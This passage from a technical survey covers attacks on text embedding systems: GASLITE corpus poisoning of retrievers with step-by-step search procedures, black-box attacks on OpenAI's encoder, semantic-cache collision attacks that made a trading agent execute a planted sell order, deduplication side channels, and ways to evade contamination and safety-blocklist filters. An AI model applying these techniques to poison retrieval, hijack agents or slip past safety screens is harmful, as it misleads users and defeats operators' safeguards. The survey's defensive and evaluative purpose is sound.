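An attacker can submit any string, whereas a training run can only reinforce text that its model writes. Most research on such attacks concerns corpus poisoning, in which the attacker builds texts to rank high for chosen queries and adds them to a searchable collection, such as Wikipedia, a forum or a company's customer records. The victim might be a person using a search engine or a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers.

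An attacker's success depends mostly on how many different queries one text has to match. An attacker who has the exact query and the encoder's weights can almost always make the text rank first. The same method does poorly on several encoders that use cosine similarity when the text has to match queries on every subject.

### Searching one token at a time

An image optimizer can follow the gradient by changing every pixel slightly. Tokens don't allow this, because nothing lies slightly to one side of the word "horse". HotFlip, a method from 2018, instead uses the gradient to decide which whole tokens are worth trying. An encoder begins by turning each token into an input vector. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the input vector at one position. Replacing token a, with vector e_a, by token b, with vector e_b, changes the score by approximately

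(e_b − e_a) · g

For example, if e_a = (1, 0), e_b = (2, −1) and g = (0.02, −0.01), then e_b − e_a = (1, −1) and the estimated gain is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.

One gradient calculation estimates how the score would change if any token in the vocabulary were placed at any position. With a vocabulary of 30,000 and 100 positions, that is 3 million swaps. The estimates are rough because the gradient describes only small steps, and a swap is a large one. Most methods therefore use the estimates to make a shortlist, run the encoder on each shortlisted text, keep the text with the highest actual score, and repeat.

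Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, developed a stronger method of this kind, called GASLITE. Each passage opens with a fixed message that the attacker wants people to see. After it come 100 tokens, the trigger, which the search is free to change. One round works as follows:

1. Make 50 copies of the trigger, each with one random token changed, and average their gradients.
2. Pick 20 positions at random.
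3. At the first position, shortlist the 128 tokens with the best estimates. Drop any that would turn into different tokens once the attacker writes the passage out as text.
4. Run the encoder on the remaining candidates, keep the best, and move on to the next position.

The search scores up to 256,000 texts over 100 rounds. For E5, this took about 55 minutes per passage on one consumer graphics card.

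The check in step 3 is necessary because the attacker submits text, which the encoder splits into tokens again. Some token sequences change in the process, and an earlier poisoning method lost much of its effect as a result. In a test on E5, a single passage produced by the full method ranked in the top ten for 85% of the queries that had guided the search. This fell to 74% without the check and 71% without the averaged gradients. Small changes to a search method can therefore make the same encoder look safer or less safe.

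### Turning many queries into one target

An attacker rarely knows the exact words someone will type, but may have a sample of likely queries. The attacker wants a passage that reaches the top ten for as many queries as possible. For each query, the threshold is the similarity score of the tenth-best passage already in the collection. Without access to the collection, the attacker doesn't know these thresholds. Counting successes also gives the search no gradient, since the count changes only when the passage crosses a threshold.

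GASLITE maximizes the average similarity instead. For query embeddings q₁, …, qₙ and a passage embedding p,

(1/n) Σ (qᵢ · p) = [(1/n) Σ qᵢ] · p = q̄ · p

The attacker embeds the queries once, averages them into a single vector q̄, and searches for a text whose embedding has a high dot product with it. The work in each round no longer depends on the number of queries. In the test on E5, a version without averaged gradients that also compared the passage with every query separately reached only 7% in the same computing time, compared with 71% for the version that used q̄. (The code was tuned for q̄, which probably widened the gap.)

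A high average similarity doesn't guarantee success on many queries. If two queries have scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the average is 0.8, but perhaps only the first score is above its query's threshold. This matters little for queries on one topic, because their embeddings lie close together and their scores tend to rise together. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, as the search went on, the average similarity correlated strongly with the share of unseen queries reached.

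As with universal translations, the average cosine can't exceed the length of the average query vector, q̄. This limit is 0.71 for two queries at right angles and only 0.1 for 100 queries all at right angles to each other. One passage therefore can't score high against many very different queries, so GASLITE sorts the queries into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and writes one passage for each group.

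### One known query

The simplest test uses a single query that the attacker knows word for word. Ben-Tov and Sharif took 50 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries and 8.8 million passages. For each query, they wrote one passage that opened with an unrelated toxic statement.

On E5, the statement alone had an average cosine of 0.685 with the query, about what unrelated texts get from that family of encoders. Pasting the query after the statement raised it to 0.881, and GASLITE raised it to 0.971. On MiniLM, a small encoder that gives unrelated texts a cosine near zero, GASLITE raised the average from 0.016 to 0.974.

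All nine encoders in the study ranked the GASLITE passage first for every query. For a query asking the name of a fictional cowboy's horse, E5 scored a passage containing the answer at 0.905 and the GASLITE passage, an insult to disabled people followed by gibberish, at 0.976. Even pasting in the query, which takes no computation, put a passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the encoder.

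The counting argument proved that collisions exist, and these results show that a search can find them. MiniLM's embeddings have 384 dimensions. If the embeddings were spread evenly, random guessing would need roughly 10¹³⁸ attempts to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a chosen target. GASLITE exceeded that similarity in about a quarter of a million attempts.

Four of the nine encoders rank by the plain dot product, without scaling embeddings to length 1. An attacker can therefore make a passage's embedding longer to raise its score for every query whose embedding points in roughly the same direction. On one of these encoders, Contriever-MS, the query about the horse scored 2.36 against itself and 4.29 against the crafted passage. This can't happen with cosine similarity, because a text's score against itself is already the maximum, 1. Contriever and Contriever-MS were by far the easiest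 targets in the study. Earlier research on poisoning often used Contriever, so the high success rates it reported are weak evidence of how easily cosine scores can be gamed.

### Unseen queries on one topic

A more realistic attacker wants to reach everyone who searches for a topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this with eight topics, including Harry Potter, vaccines and mortgages. For each topic, they used half of the related MS MARCO queries to guide the search and the other half to test the result. Each crafted passage carried a negative statement about its topic. The table gives the share of unseen queries for which at least one crafted passage reached the top ten, along with results for general queries.

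| Encoder | Score | Topic, 1 passage | Topic, 10 passages | General queries, 100 passages | General queries, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
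| multi-qa-mpnet | Dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

With ten passages among 8.8 million, GASLITE reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine encoders. The three hardest encoders to attack all use cosine similarity, compared with only two of the other six, Arctic and E5. Even on those three, GASLITE put a passage in the top 100 for nearly every query. In systems where a slower, more accurate model re-ranks the first hundred results, the passage would at least reach that model.

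The test queries might have been too similar to the ones the attacker already had, so the researchers looked at only the 30% of test queries least similar to any of the attacker's. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone queries and from 72% to 59% for mortgage queries, so most of the effect remained. An attacker may not need real queries, since about 250 queries per topic written by a language model sometimes worked about as well.

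The attack also worked against strong competition. The researchers invented a phone brand and described its phone as one that deletes the owner's most important photos and sets alarms for 3 a.m. They then added to the collection 200 passages promoting rival phones. Ten plain copies of the description did not reach E5's top ten for any shopper's query. With GASLITE triggers, the brand appeared for 76% of unseen queries, about as often as the iPhone, which was mentioned in roughly 115,000 passages.

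Another test used OpenWebUI, a chat program that searches a user's documents with MiniLM by default. The researchers loaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted ten passages they had already made for MS MARCO. OpenWebUI split the books in its own way, often joining a crafted passage to ordinary text. At least one of the passages still reached the top three for 65% of 20 questions about Harry's character, and 35% of the chatbot's answers turned negative, compared with none for the clean books. When the researchers inserted only the negative message, the program retrieved it for 5% of questions. The sample is small, but the researchers never tuned the passages to these books or questions.

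### Queries on every subject

For the hardest task, the researchers used GASLITE to generate 100 passages from 25,000 queries on all subjects, then tested the passages on about 7,000 other queries. The attack's success rate was between 5% and 20% on four encoders, below 4% on three, and 54% and 94% on the two Contriever models.

The last column of the table helps to explain the low figures. Instead of searching for text, the researchers placed 100 vectors exactly at the averages of the query groups and counted how often these would reach the top ten. This is roughly what a perfect search would achieve with the same grouping. (For dot-product encoders, they gave the vectors a length that only 1% of ordinary passages exceed.)

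On MiniLM, even the ideal vectors reached the top ten for only 1.3% of queries. The limit there is the number of passages, since 100 vectors can't be close enough to queries on every subject. On Arctic and E5, the ideal vectors did four to five times as well as GASLITE. A better search might narrow that gap, but there may be no text whose embedding comes close to those vectors.

The attack's success also depends on the collection. On Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, 100 crafted passages reached the top ten on E5 for 45% of general queries, compared with 9.5% on MS MARCO. On MiniLM, the figure for Natural Questions was only 3.7%. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference between collections to MS MARCO's harder mix of queries.

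### Larger encoders

Most of these encoders have about 110 million parameters, and many newer ones are far larger. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked eight encoders in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (April 2026). Six were built on large language models, and the other two, Contriever and BGE-M3, were of the older type. They used a version of HotFlip with full access to the weights. Each document had 50 tokens and carried no message, so the search could choose every token. The table shows how often at least one of 50 documents reached the top 20 for unseen general queries in three collections.

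| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Contriever was again an outlier, which Li and colleagues also link to its dot product. Within the Qwen3 family, larger encoders seem harder to attack. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the success rate fell from 25% on the encoder with 0.6 billion parameters to 11% on the one with 8 billion. Size doesn't explain all the results, though, since Linq was much easier to attack on HotpotQA than on MS MARCO. GTE's zeros also remain unexplained, because its developers have not published the details of its training.

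### Would a stronger search change the zeros?

A weak search can make an encoder look safe. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GTR-T5 with general queries, an older method based on HotFlip never reached the top ten and reached the top 100 for only 0.04% of queries. GASLITE reached the top ten for 3.4% of queries and the top 100 for 27%, while the ideal vectors did so for 11.5% and 54%. The older method's poor result was therefore mostly due to its weak search.

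Search methods also continue to improve. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) present a software framework that runs many of them under the same conditions. They first compared 14 methods for making language models ignore their safety training, a task that uses the same kind of token search. The most basic form of HotFlip, which makes the swap with the best estimated effect without testing it, came last. When they repeated the comparison on four encoders, including two from the Qwen3 family, the ranking was nearly the same (rank correlation 0.94).

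The three leading methods on encoders all came from work on language models, and they outperformed GASLITE. GASLITE ran with lighter settings than in its original study, averaging 10 gradients instead of 50 and changing 7 positions per round instead of 20, but the comparison still suggests that stronger attacks exist. Li and colleagues' version of HotFlip includes later improvements and may be better than the basic one, but their low figures for encoders such as Qwen3 and ReasonIR are still best read as lower limits on what an attacker could do.

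GTE's zeros are harder to interpret. It may be that no 50 documents can cover such varied queries, as seems to be true of 100 passages on MiniLM, or that the gradient is a poor guide on this encoder and the search got stuck. A quick way to help separate these explanations would be to average the embeddings in each of the 50 query groups and count how often the resulting vectors would reach the top 20. A high count would mean that the search was at fault, and a count near zero would mean that a stronger search for the same targets wouldn't help.

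Neither answer would make GTE safe against narrower attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked 12 encoders with GASLITE, including three newer models they tested separately, and reached the top ten for every known query on all of them. With ten passages on a topic, GASLITE reached the top ten for 43% of unseen queries on the smallest Qwen3 encoder, 20% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella, and 53% on GTE-ModernBERT, which is a different encoder from the GTE model with the zeros. On MS MARCO, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder retrieved Li and colleagues' documents for only 0.3% of general queries. Differences in size and search method account for some of this contrast, but a single topic is also much easier to target than every subject at once.

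### Searching without the weights

Some companies keep their encoders' weights secret and sell access through an API, which returns an embedding for any text a customer submits. Without the weights, the attacker can't compute gradients but can still search for a higher score. The attacker can embed the sample queries through the API, average their embeddings, and compute the cosine between that average and the embedding of each new version of a passage.

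Ben-Tov and Sharif tried this with TROPT on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They used random search, which works as follows:

1. Replace a short run of neighboring tokens with random ones, in many different ways.
2. Request an embedding for each new version.
3. Keep the version with the highest cosine if it beats the current one, and repeat.

The method starts with larger changes and moves to smaller ones as the text improves. For comparison, the researchers used GASLITE to attack E5 with full access to E5's weights. For each attack, they used 61 queries about Harry Potter and added ten crafted passages to the millions in MS MARCO. On both encoders, a crafted passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of 62 unseen queries.

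This result contradicts the idea that attacks on similarity scores need unrealistic access. It also fits poorly with the conditional view, which holds that an attacker gets much less far with query access than with gradients. But the test covered only one topic, and its 62 queries give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The two encoders also differ, so the results don't show how much a gradient would have added on OpenAI's. In the comparison on language models, a method that replaced the gradient with random numbers ranked about as high as a standard gradient method. The three best methods on encoders all used gradients, so having the weights still seems to help when computing power is limited.

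### Attacks through a substitute encoder

An attacker who can't get embeddings from the target has to rely on transfer from other encoders. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the documents they had made for each of their eight encoders to the collections of the other seven. The success rate was below 1% for every pair, including ReasonEmbed and the Qwen3 encoder, which both come from Qwen3 language models. Documents made for other encoders almost never worked even against Contriever, the easiest target in the direct attacks.

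Ben-Tov and Sharif found somewhat more transfer with GASLITE passages. It was limited overall but occurred between related encoders, such as Contriever and Contriever-MS, or E5 and Arctic, which was trained starting from E5. Transfer was weaker when the passages had to match a wide range of queries.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, don't rely on an encoder that happens to resemble the target. They train one to imitate it. Their attacker can send queries to a search system and see the ten documents it returns, but gets no embeddings or scores. The attack has two stages. The first builds the substitute:

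1. Send a set of training queries to the system and record the top ten documents for each.
2. Send each of those documents back as a query, which gives up to 100 further results per original query.
3. Train a BERT encoder by contrastive training. The original top ten count as matches, and the negatives come from the further results and from other queries' results.

In the second stage, the attacker collects documents that the system returns for one target query, groups them with the substitute encoder, and picks a central document from each group. The attacker attaches one of these to the document they want to promote. Synonym swaps then improve the combined text d, guided by the substitute's gradients. The swaps aim to reduce

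λ · ‖f(d) − c‖² + (1 − λ) · [1 − cos(f(d), f(q))]

Here f is the substitute encoder, q the target query and c the embedding of the attached document. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favors closeness to that document over closeness to the query. Wei and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier attacks on encoders, especially for documents that started far down the ranking.

Part of this success may come from real relevance rather than a flaw in the encoder, because the promoted text contains a document that is relevant to the query. But adding relevant text was much less effective than GASLITE in one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on E5. A language model summarized the top results for an attacker's sample queries, and the researchers added the summaries to their messages. Ten such passages reached the top ten for 2% of unseen mortgage queries and 18% of Harry Potter queries,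 while GASLITE reached 72% and 81%.

The different results on transfer are easier to reconcile when the attacks stand side by side:

| Attack | What the target reveals | Queries to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing HotFlip documents | Nothing | Any subject | Below 1% for every pair of encoders |
| Reusing GASLITE passages | Nothing | One query, one topic or any subject | Limited, mostly between related encoders |
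| SentAttack | Its top ten documents | One query | Better than earlier attacks |
| Random search on OpenAI's encoder | Embeddings | One topic | 72–76% |

Direct transfer to general queries combines the two hardest conditions: the documents had to match thousands of unrelated queries, and the attacker learned nothing about the target model. Most of the documents were also weak on the models they were made for. Those made for GTE never reached the top 20 on GTE itself, so there was little reason to expect them to succeed elsewhere. Those made for Contriever did very well on Contriever, but probably because their embeddings were long, and length doesn't affect cosine similarity.

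Attacks have more room to transfer when they target a single known query, because the text can contain the query's own words and the language of relevant documents, and every competent encoder responds to those. A substitute model that imitates the target's rankings should help further, because its gradients point toward changes that are likely to raise the target's score too. Li and colleagues chose not to train substitutes, partly because a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is. They warn that attacks using a good substitute could come close to the results with full access.

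An attacker who learns nothing from the target could still do better than reusing documents optimized against one encoder. They could optimize a text against several public encoders at once, over many simulated queries, and keep only the changes that raise the lowest score among them. This would favor features the encoders share over the quirks of any one.

An attacker needs none of this against the many systems that use public encoders such as MiniLM, which had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. Keeping the encoder's identity secret makes an attack harder, but an attacker can still train a substitute on the ranked lists from a public search box.

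## Can a similarity threshold work as a filter?

A filter makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to game it, so its error rate on ordinary text matters as well as its resistance to attack.

### Two errors, one threshold

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 texts against a list of banned ones, and 100 of the 10,000 are reworded copies of something on the list. The filter rejects any text whose cosine with a banned text reaches the threshold. The counts here are invented:

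| Threshold | Copies rejected | Copies let through (evasions) | Harmless texts rejected (collisions) | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |

The filter wrongly rejects 5% of harmless texts at a threshold of 0.80 and 1% at 0.90, but harmless texts are so common that most rejections are mistakes at both thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 prevents 396 wrongful rejections but lets through 30 more copies, so it is worth doing only if letting a copy through is less than about 13 times as harmful as rejecting a harmless text.

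A similarity threshold can catch every copy and pass every harmless text only if every copy scores higher than every harmless text. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), which proposes a defense for semantic caches, points out that a threshold that admits a valid match also admits any invalid match with a higher score.

A threshold also has to suit the encoder, because baseline scores differ between encoders. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), a cut-off of 0.55 with MiniLM corresponded to 0.85 with gte-base. Matching the cut-offs this way makes the two encoders about equally strict, but it doesn't show that either cut-off is accurate.

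### Deduplication

Collections of web data contain many near-copies, and training on them wastes computation. Exact matching finds identical files but misses a cropped photo or a sentence with a few synonyms swapped in. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, introduced a method that finds such copies with embeddings:

1. Embed every item with an existing model (CLIP for images, the language model OPT for text).
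2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means, using 50,000 clusters for images and 11,000 for text.
3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine of every pair.
4. Treat two items as duplicates if their cosine is above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number.
5. From each group of duplicates, keep the item least similar to the center of the cluster and drop the rest.

Comparing 440 million images with each other would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, so the method compares them only within clusters, which takes about 4.6 × 10¹². It therefore misses near-copies that fall into different clusters. The rule for which copy to keep mattered very little.

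Abbas and colleagues tested the method on LAION-440M, a collection of captioned web images. Half of the images had a duplicate at a cosine similarity of about 0.97, and one cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. The researchers then trained CLIP models on reduced versions of the collection. Removing 37% of the images barely changed accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, and removing 50% lowered it by 0.47 percentage points. Average accuracy on 24 tasks rose when they removed 37%, but the change on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 15.3.

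The threshold ε was adjusted on a tenth of the clusters to give a final collection of a chosen size, not a particular error rate. The good results therefore show that models can do without the removed items, not that all of those items were duplicates. Some of the removed text probably wasn't duplicate, because the method grouped pages written from the same template that differed in only a few words, such as a place name, and two such pages can state different facts.

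Developers now use this kind of filter routinely. NVIDIA offers a SemDeDup tool, and *SieveIVF* (2026) describes a faster search for near-copies in the data for Tencent's Hunyuan models. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that a similar procedure removed about 30% of its training videos. Choosing the threshold is still a problem. *CuraWeb* (2026) argues that a fixed cut-off such as 0.95 removes too many web pages, and replaces it with a weighted vote for pairs that score between 0.90 and 1.00.

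### Using deduplication to learn what is in a dataset

Published attacks on embedding-based deduplication are rare. The most direct one, in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023), tests whether a particular image was in a model's training data. The attacker adds several images to the data before deduplication. Each is similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate, but no two of the added images count as duplicates of each other.

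The geometry allows this. Let t be the target's embedding, with length 1, and let α be the threshold. Give each added image an embedding

xᵢ = α·t + √(1 − α²)·eᵢ

where the eᵢ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to t and to one another. Then each added image has a cosine of α with the target, but only α² with the other added images. At a threshold of 0.9, these are 0.9 and 0.81. If the target is in the data, the filter links all the added images to it and keeps only one of the group. If the target is absent, they all survive. The attacker then questions the trained model to learn which of these happened.

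Debenedetti and colleagues tested an attack that exploits deduplication on small image classifiers, adding eight images per target. It identified 96.0% of the targets that were in the data and wrongly flagged 0.1% of those that weren't. Without deduplication, the best attack they tested identified 30.5%. The attacker must be able to add mislabeled training images and roughly guess the similarity threshold, but a guess off by 2% still left most of the added images in place.

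They still recommend deduplication, because models memorize repeated data much more readily, which is a greater privacy risk. They also attacked text deduplication, but the method they attacked removes exact repeated passages, so the result doesn't show that text embeddings leak information in the same way.

### Test questions in the training data

Decontamination is closely related to deduplication. Developers remove training texts that overlap with benchmark questions, because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill they test. Evasion is the more harmful error here, and it is easy to study because anyone can reword a test question and see whether the filter finds it.

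In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword or translate benchmark questions. Training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, raised its score on that test from 54.8% to 85.9%. A filter based on shared 10-grams (runs of ten words or word pieces) caught none of the reworded questions.

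Embedding filters did better. In each of three MMLU subjects, Yang and colleagues tested two encoders on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs, with a threshold of 0.5, and then repeated the test with Chinese translations. Their F1 scores imply roughly these numbers of catches out of 100:

| Encoder | Change to the question | Algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-MiniLM | Reworded in English | 99 | 98 | 70 |
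| multi-qa-MiniLM | Translated into Chinese | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Multilingual encoder | Reworded in English | 99 | 97 | 6 |
| Multilingual encoder | Translated into Chinese | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The encoders also flagged between 0 and 13 of the random pairs. An embedding filter usually caught simple rewording, but translation got past an encoder that wasn't trained for it. The multilingual encoder's 6 catches in US history are odd, because it caught 99 translations of the same questions. Yang and colleagues also found that no single threshold suited every subject. A threshold of 0.8 would work for algebra but miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

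One proposed check uses the encoder only to shortlist similar training texts, then has a language model compare each one with the benchmark question. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, tested this check against a developer who deliberately cheats. It caught more than 97% of ordinary rewordings, but only 11.9% to 50.2%, depending on the benchmark, when GPT-4 had rewritten the questions more heavily.

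A cheating developer can also run the check first and train only on the questions that pass. In the experiments, this raised accuracy on the contaminated half of the benchmarks by about 4 percentage points when the questions appeared once in training, and by about 8 when they appeared five times. Heavy rewriting made these gains much smaller than those from training on the original questions. Dekoninck and colleagues didn't test an embedding threshold on its own, and their figures don't separate the encoder's misses from the language model's.

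Contamination also gets past filters unintentionally. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, after its developers had decontaminated that data. They used a large encoder to find the training texts closest to each test problem, and a language model to check a sample of those texts for semantic duplicates, meaning texts that teach what is needed to solve the problem. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

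None of the standard filters tested removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. One of them, an embedding similarity threshold of 0.8 using an encoder for program code, removed 0.20% of the MBPP duplicates. The definition of a duplicate is broad, so all the filters look worse than they would if they only had to find reworded questions.

A threshold on the larger encoder would find more duplicates, but many of its matches would be wrong. Among the sampled pairs with a cosine above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates, so 15% to 40% of the matches would be wrong. Removing those wrong matches would also bring little benefit. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on close but non-duplicate neighbors of test problems, its benchmark scores didn't improve.

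Some developers still rely on shared wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searches for matching 8-grams and acknowledges that this misses paraphrased or translated questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-grams. *DecomposeRL* (2026) adds cosine thresholds, at 0.70 for duplicates within its training claims and 0.90 for matches with its test claims. A leaked test claim probably does more harm than a lost training claim, so the lower threshold would seem better suited to the test claims.

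### Semantic caches on ordinary questions

Every wrong match in a semantic cache sends a wrong answer to a user, so the errors don't average out. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) measured these errors in GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, using pairs of Quora questions that people had labeled as duplicates or not. MiniLM found candidates above the threshold, and a second model picked the best one.

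Cheema and colleagues tested a cache that reuses answers to repeated questions. At a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 90% of its matches were right. At 0.97, with one of the two models they tried for the second step, 97% were right, but the cache found only about a fifth of the duplicates. At that threshold, for every 1,000 repeated questions, it would reuse about 200 answers correctly, miss about 800 chances to reuse one and return about 6 wrong answers. They consider a 3% error rate too high for real services, which they say usually need at least 99% of matches to be right.

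Other researchers count errors differently. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) sets a limit δ on the share of all queries that the cache answers wrongly:

(1/T) Σₜ hₜ(1 − cₜ) ≤ δ

Here T is the number of queries, hₜ is 1 if the cache answers query t and 0 otherwise, and cₜ is 1 if the stored answer is right. If a cache answers 20% of queries and 3% of those answers are wrong, then 0.6% of all queries get a wrong answer from the cache. The cache would meet a 1% limit on that share but still fail Cheema and colleagues' standard.

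Improving the threshold has limited benefit. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports that work on an earlier system, vCache, showed heavy overlap between the scores of right and wrong matches. vCache therefore learns a separate curve for each stored entry to estimate the chance of a right answer at each similarity score. This guarantees a limit on errors only if the curve has the right shape and the queries are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An attacker who chooses queries deliberately violates the second condition.

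### Key collisions

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is about the conflict between tolerating rewording and preventing collisions. A semantic cache looks up stored answers using the question's embedding as the key. The key has to stay nearly the same when someone rewords the question, or the cache would rarely find a match. A secure hash function needs the opposite property, called the avalanche effect. Flipping one bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of 50%, so that someone searching for a collision can't tell whether a small change to the input has brought them closer to one.

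Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on wrong matches. If a stored answer is right for a share g of all queries and the cache returns it for a share h, then at least

1 − g/h

of those matches are wrong. An answer that is right for 2% of queries but goes out for 3% is wrong at least a third of the time. The formula is a warning against permissive thresholds, but it doesn't prove that every cache has collisions, because the limit is zero or negative whenever h is no larger than g.

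In experiments on a cache that several users share, an attacker submits a malicious prompt with added text that moves its embedding close to that of an ordinary question. The system stores its response to the malicious prompt and returns it when another user asks the ordinary question. The attacker doesn't need to edit the cache or see the encoder's weights.

The researchers tested 50 ordinary questions at a similarity threshold of 0.8. The stronger version of the attack, which checked its candidates on the target cache, made the cache return the planted response for about 86% of the questions. A version that did most of its checking on a substitute encoder succeeded for 80% to 83%, and a simpler search method succeeded for about 35%. On caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, the two main versions succeeded 78% to 88% of the time. In one demonstration, a user asked a trading agent about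 market news, and the agent carried out a planted order to sell 5,000 shares.

The attack also transferred well to other encoders. Texts optimized on one of four small encoders matched on that encoder 92% to 94% of the time and on the other three 49.8% to 86.9% of the time. In corpus poisoning, by contrast, reused documents had succeeded for fewer than 1% of general queries. Two differences favor the cache attack. It targets one known question, and it needs a cosine of 0.8, whereas a poisoned document must rank above millions of other passages.

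A threshold of 0.8 is easy to reach on one of the encoders, a small version of E5, because E5 models give even unrelated texts high scores. But this can't explain all the results, because attacks also succeeded on MiniLM, which gives unrelated texts cosines near zero. They succeeded 93.4% of the time with texts optimized on MiniLM itself and 80.1% of the time with texts optimized on a different encoder.

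The test favored the attacker in one respect, because the user's question always had the exact wording that the attack targeted. A real attacker has to guess what people will ask. The cache's tolerance for rewording should make guessing easier, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

### Similarity checks inside a search

Researchers have also used similarity thresholds to constrain automated searches. TextFooler, a 2020 program, tests text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. To preserve the sentence's meaning, it requires a minimum similarity between each word and its replacement, and between the embeddings of the original and new sentences.

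Later that year, Morris and colleagues had people examine the results and found that the altered sentences often didn't keep their original meaning. Preserving the meaning required much higher similarity thresholds. With those thresholds and stricter grammar checks, the attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness therefore came from the similarity check's mistakes.

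Searching for edits that change a classifier's answer makes the similarity check's mistakes far more common than they would be in a random sample. Suppose that only 1% of the edits that pass the check change the meaning. A good classifier should change its answer for most of these, say 90%, and for perhaps 1% of the harmless edits. Among the edits that change the classifier's answer, 0.9% ÷ (0.9% + 0.99%), or about 48%, then have a different meaning, compared with 1% of all edits that pass the check. This increase occurs even though the search never looks for errors in the encoder.

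### Screening prompts and answers for safety

A blocklist of known harmful requests can screen new prompts by embedding similarity, which catches close variants with little computation. The decontamination results suggest that people might get past it by translating or heavily rewriting a request, since both lower the chance of a match. Researchers have also found that adding certain short strings can shift similarity scores for almost any text.

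Checks for hallucination, where a language model invents facts, use the score the other way round, flagging an answer if its similarity to the source document is too low. The main risk is then a collision, where a false answer closely resembles the source. In Adeola's test, a threshold of 0.9 would have passed the average copy with one false fact and flagged the average faithful rewrite. Wrong figures are no easier to catch, since the encoders in Deng and colleagues' test performed close to chance on numbers.

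Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this. In the agent safety check that Frias studied, a threshold high enough to catch the change from "withhold" to "administer" would probably also reject many faithful rewordings.

### Which filters can tolerate the errors

Deduplication of training data can usually tolerate a similarity threshold's errors. A wrong removal loses one item out of millions, and a missed duplicate wastes a little computation. The main exceptions are collections where rare items matter, such as legal or medical records that share a template, and private data that outsiders can add to.

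In decontamination, a false match does little harm and a missed copy does a lot, so developers can set a low threshold and have a language model check the flagged texts. This is a reasonable way to find accidental copies, but it can't expose a developer who wants to cheat, because that developer runs the filter.

Some errors are acceptable in a semantic cache that serves a single user or gives general information that people can easily check. A cache that strangers share is much riskier, especially if an agent acts on the stored answers. Even without an attacker, a service with a million cache matches a day and a 3% error rate would return 30,000 wrong answers daily.

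Safety filters have the least room for error. If letting through one dangerous request does a thousand times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the hypothetical filter at the start of this section should use a threshold of 0.80 or lower, where at least 85% of its rejections would probably be mistakes. Few services could block that many legitimate requests, though they could send flagged requests for a slower check. Similarity can therefore help decide which prompts need a closer look, but it shouldn't alone determine which ones are safe.

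## Would a better embedding space remove the problem?

Some encoders are much harder to game than others. Part of the difference may come from how they arrange their embeddings. If so, developers could train encoders to use a safer arrangement. The evidence suggests that this would make it harder for one text to match many unrelated queries, but it would probably do little against an attacker who knows the query, or even just the topic.

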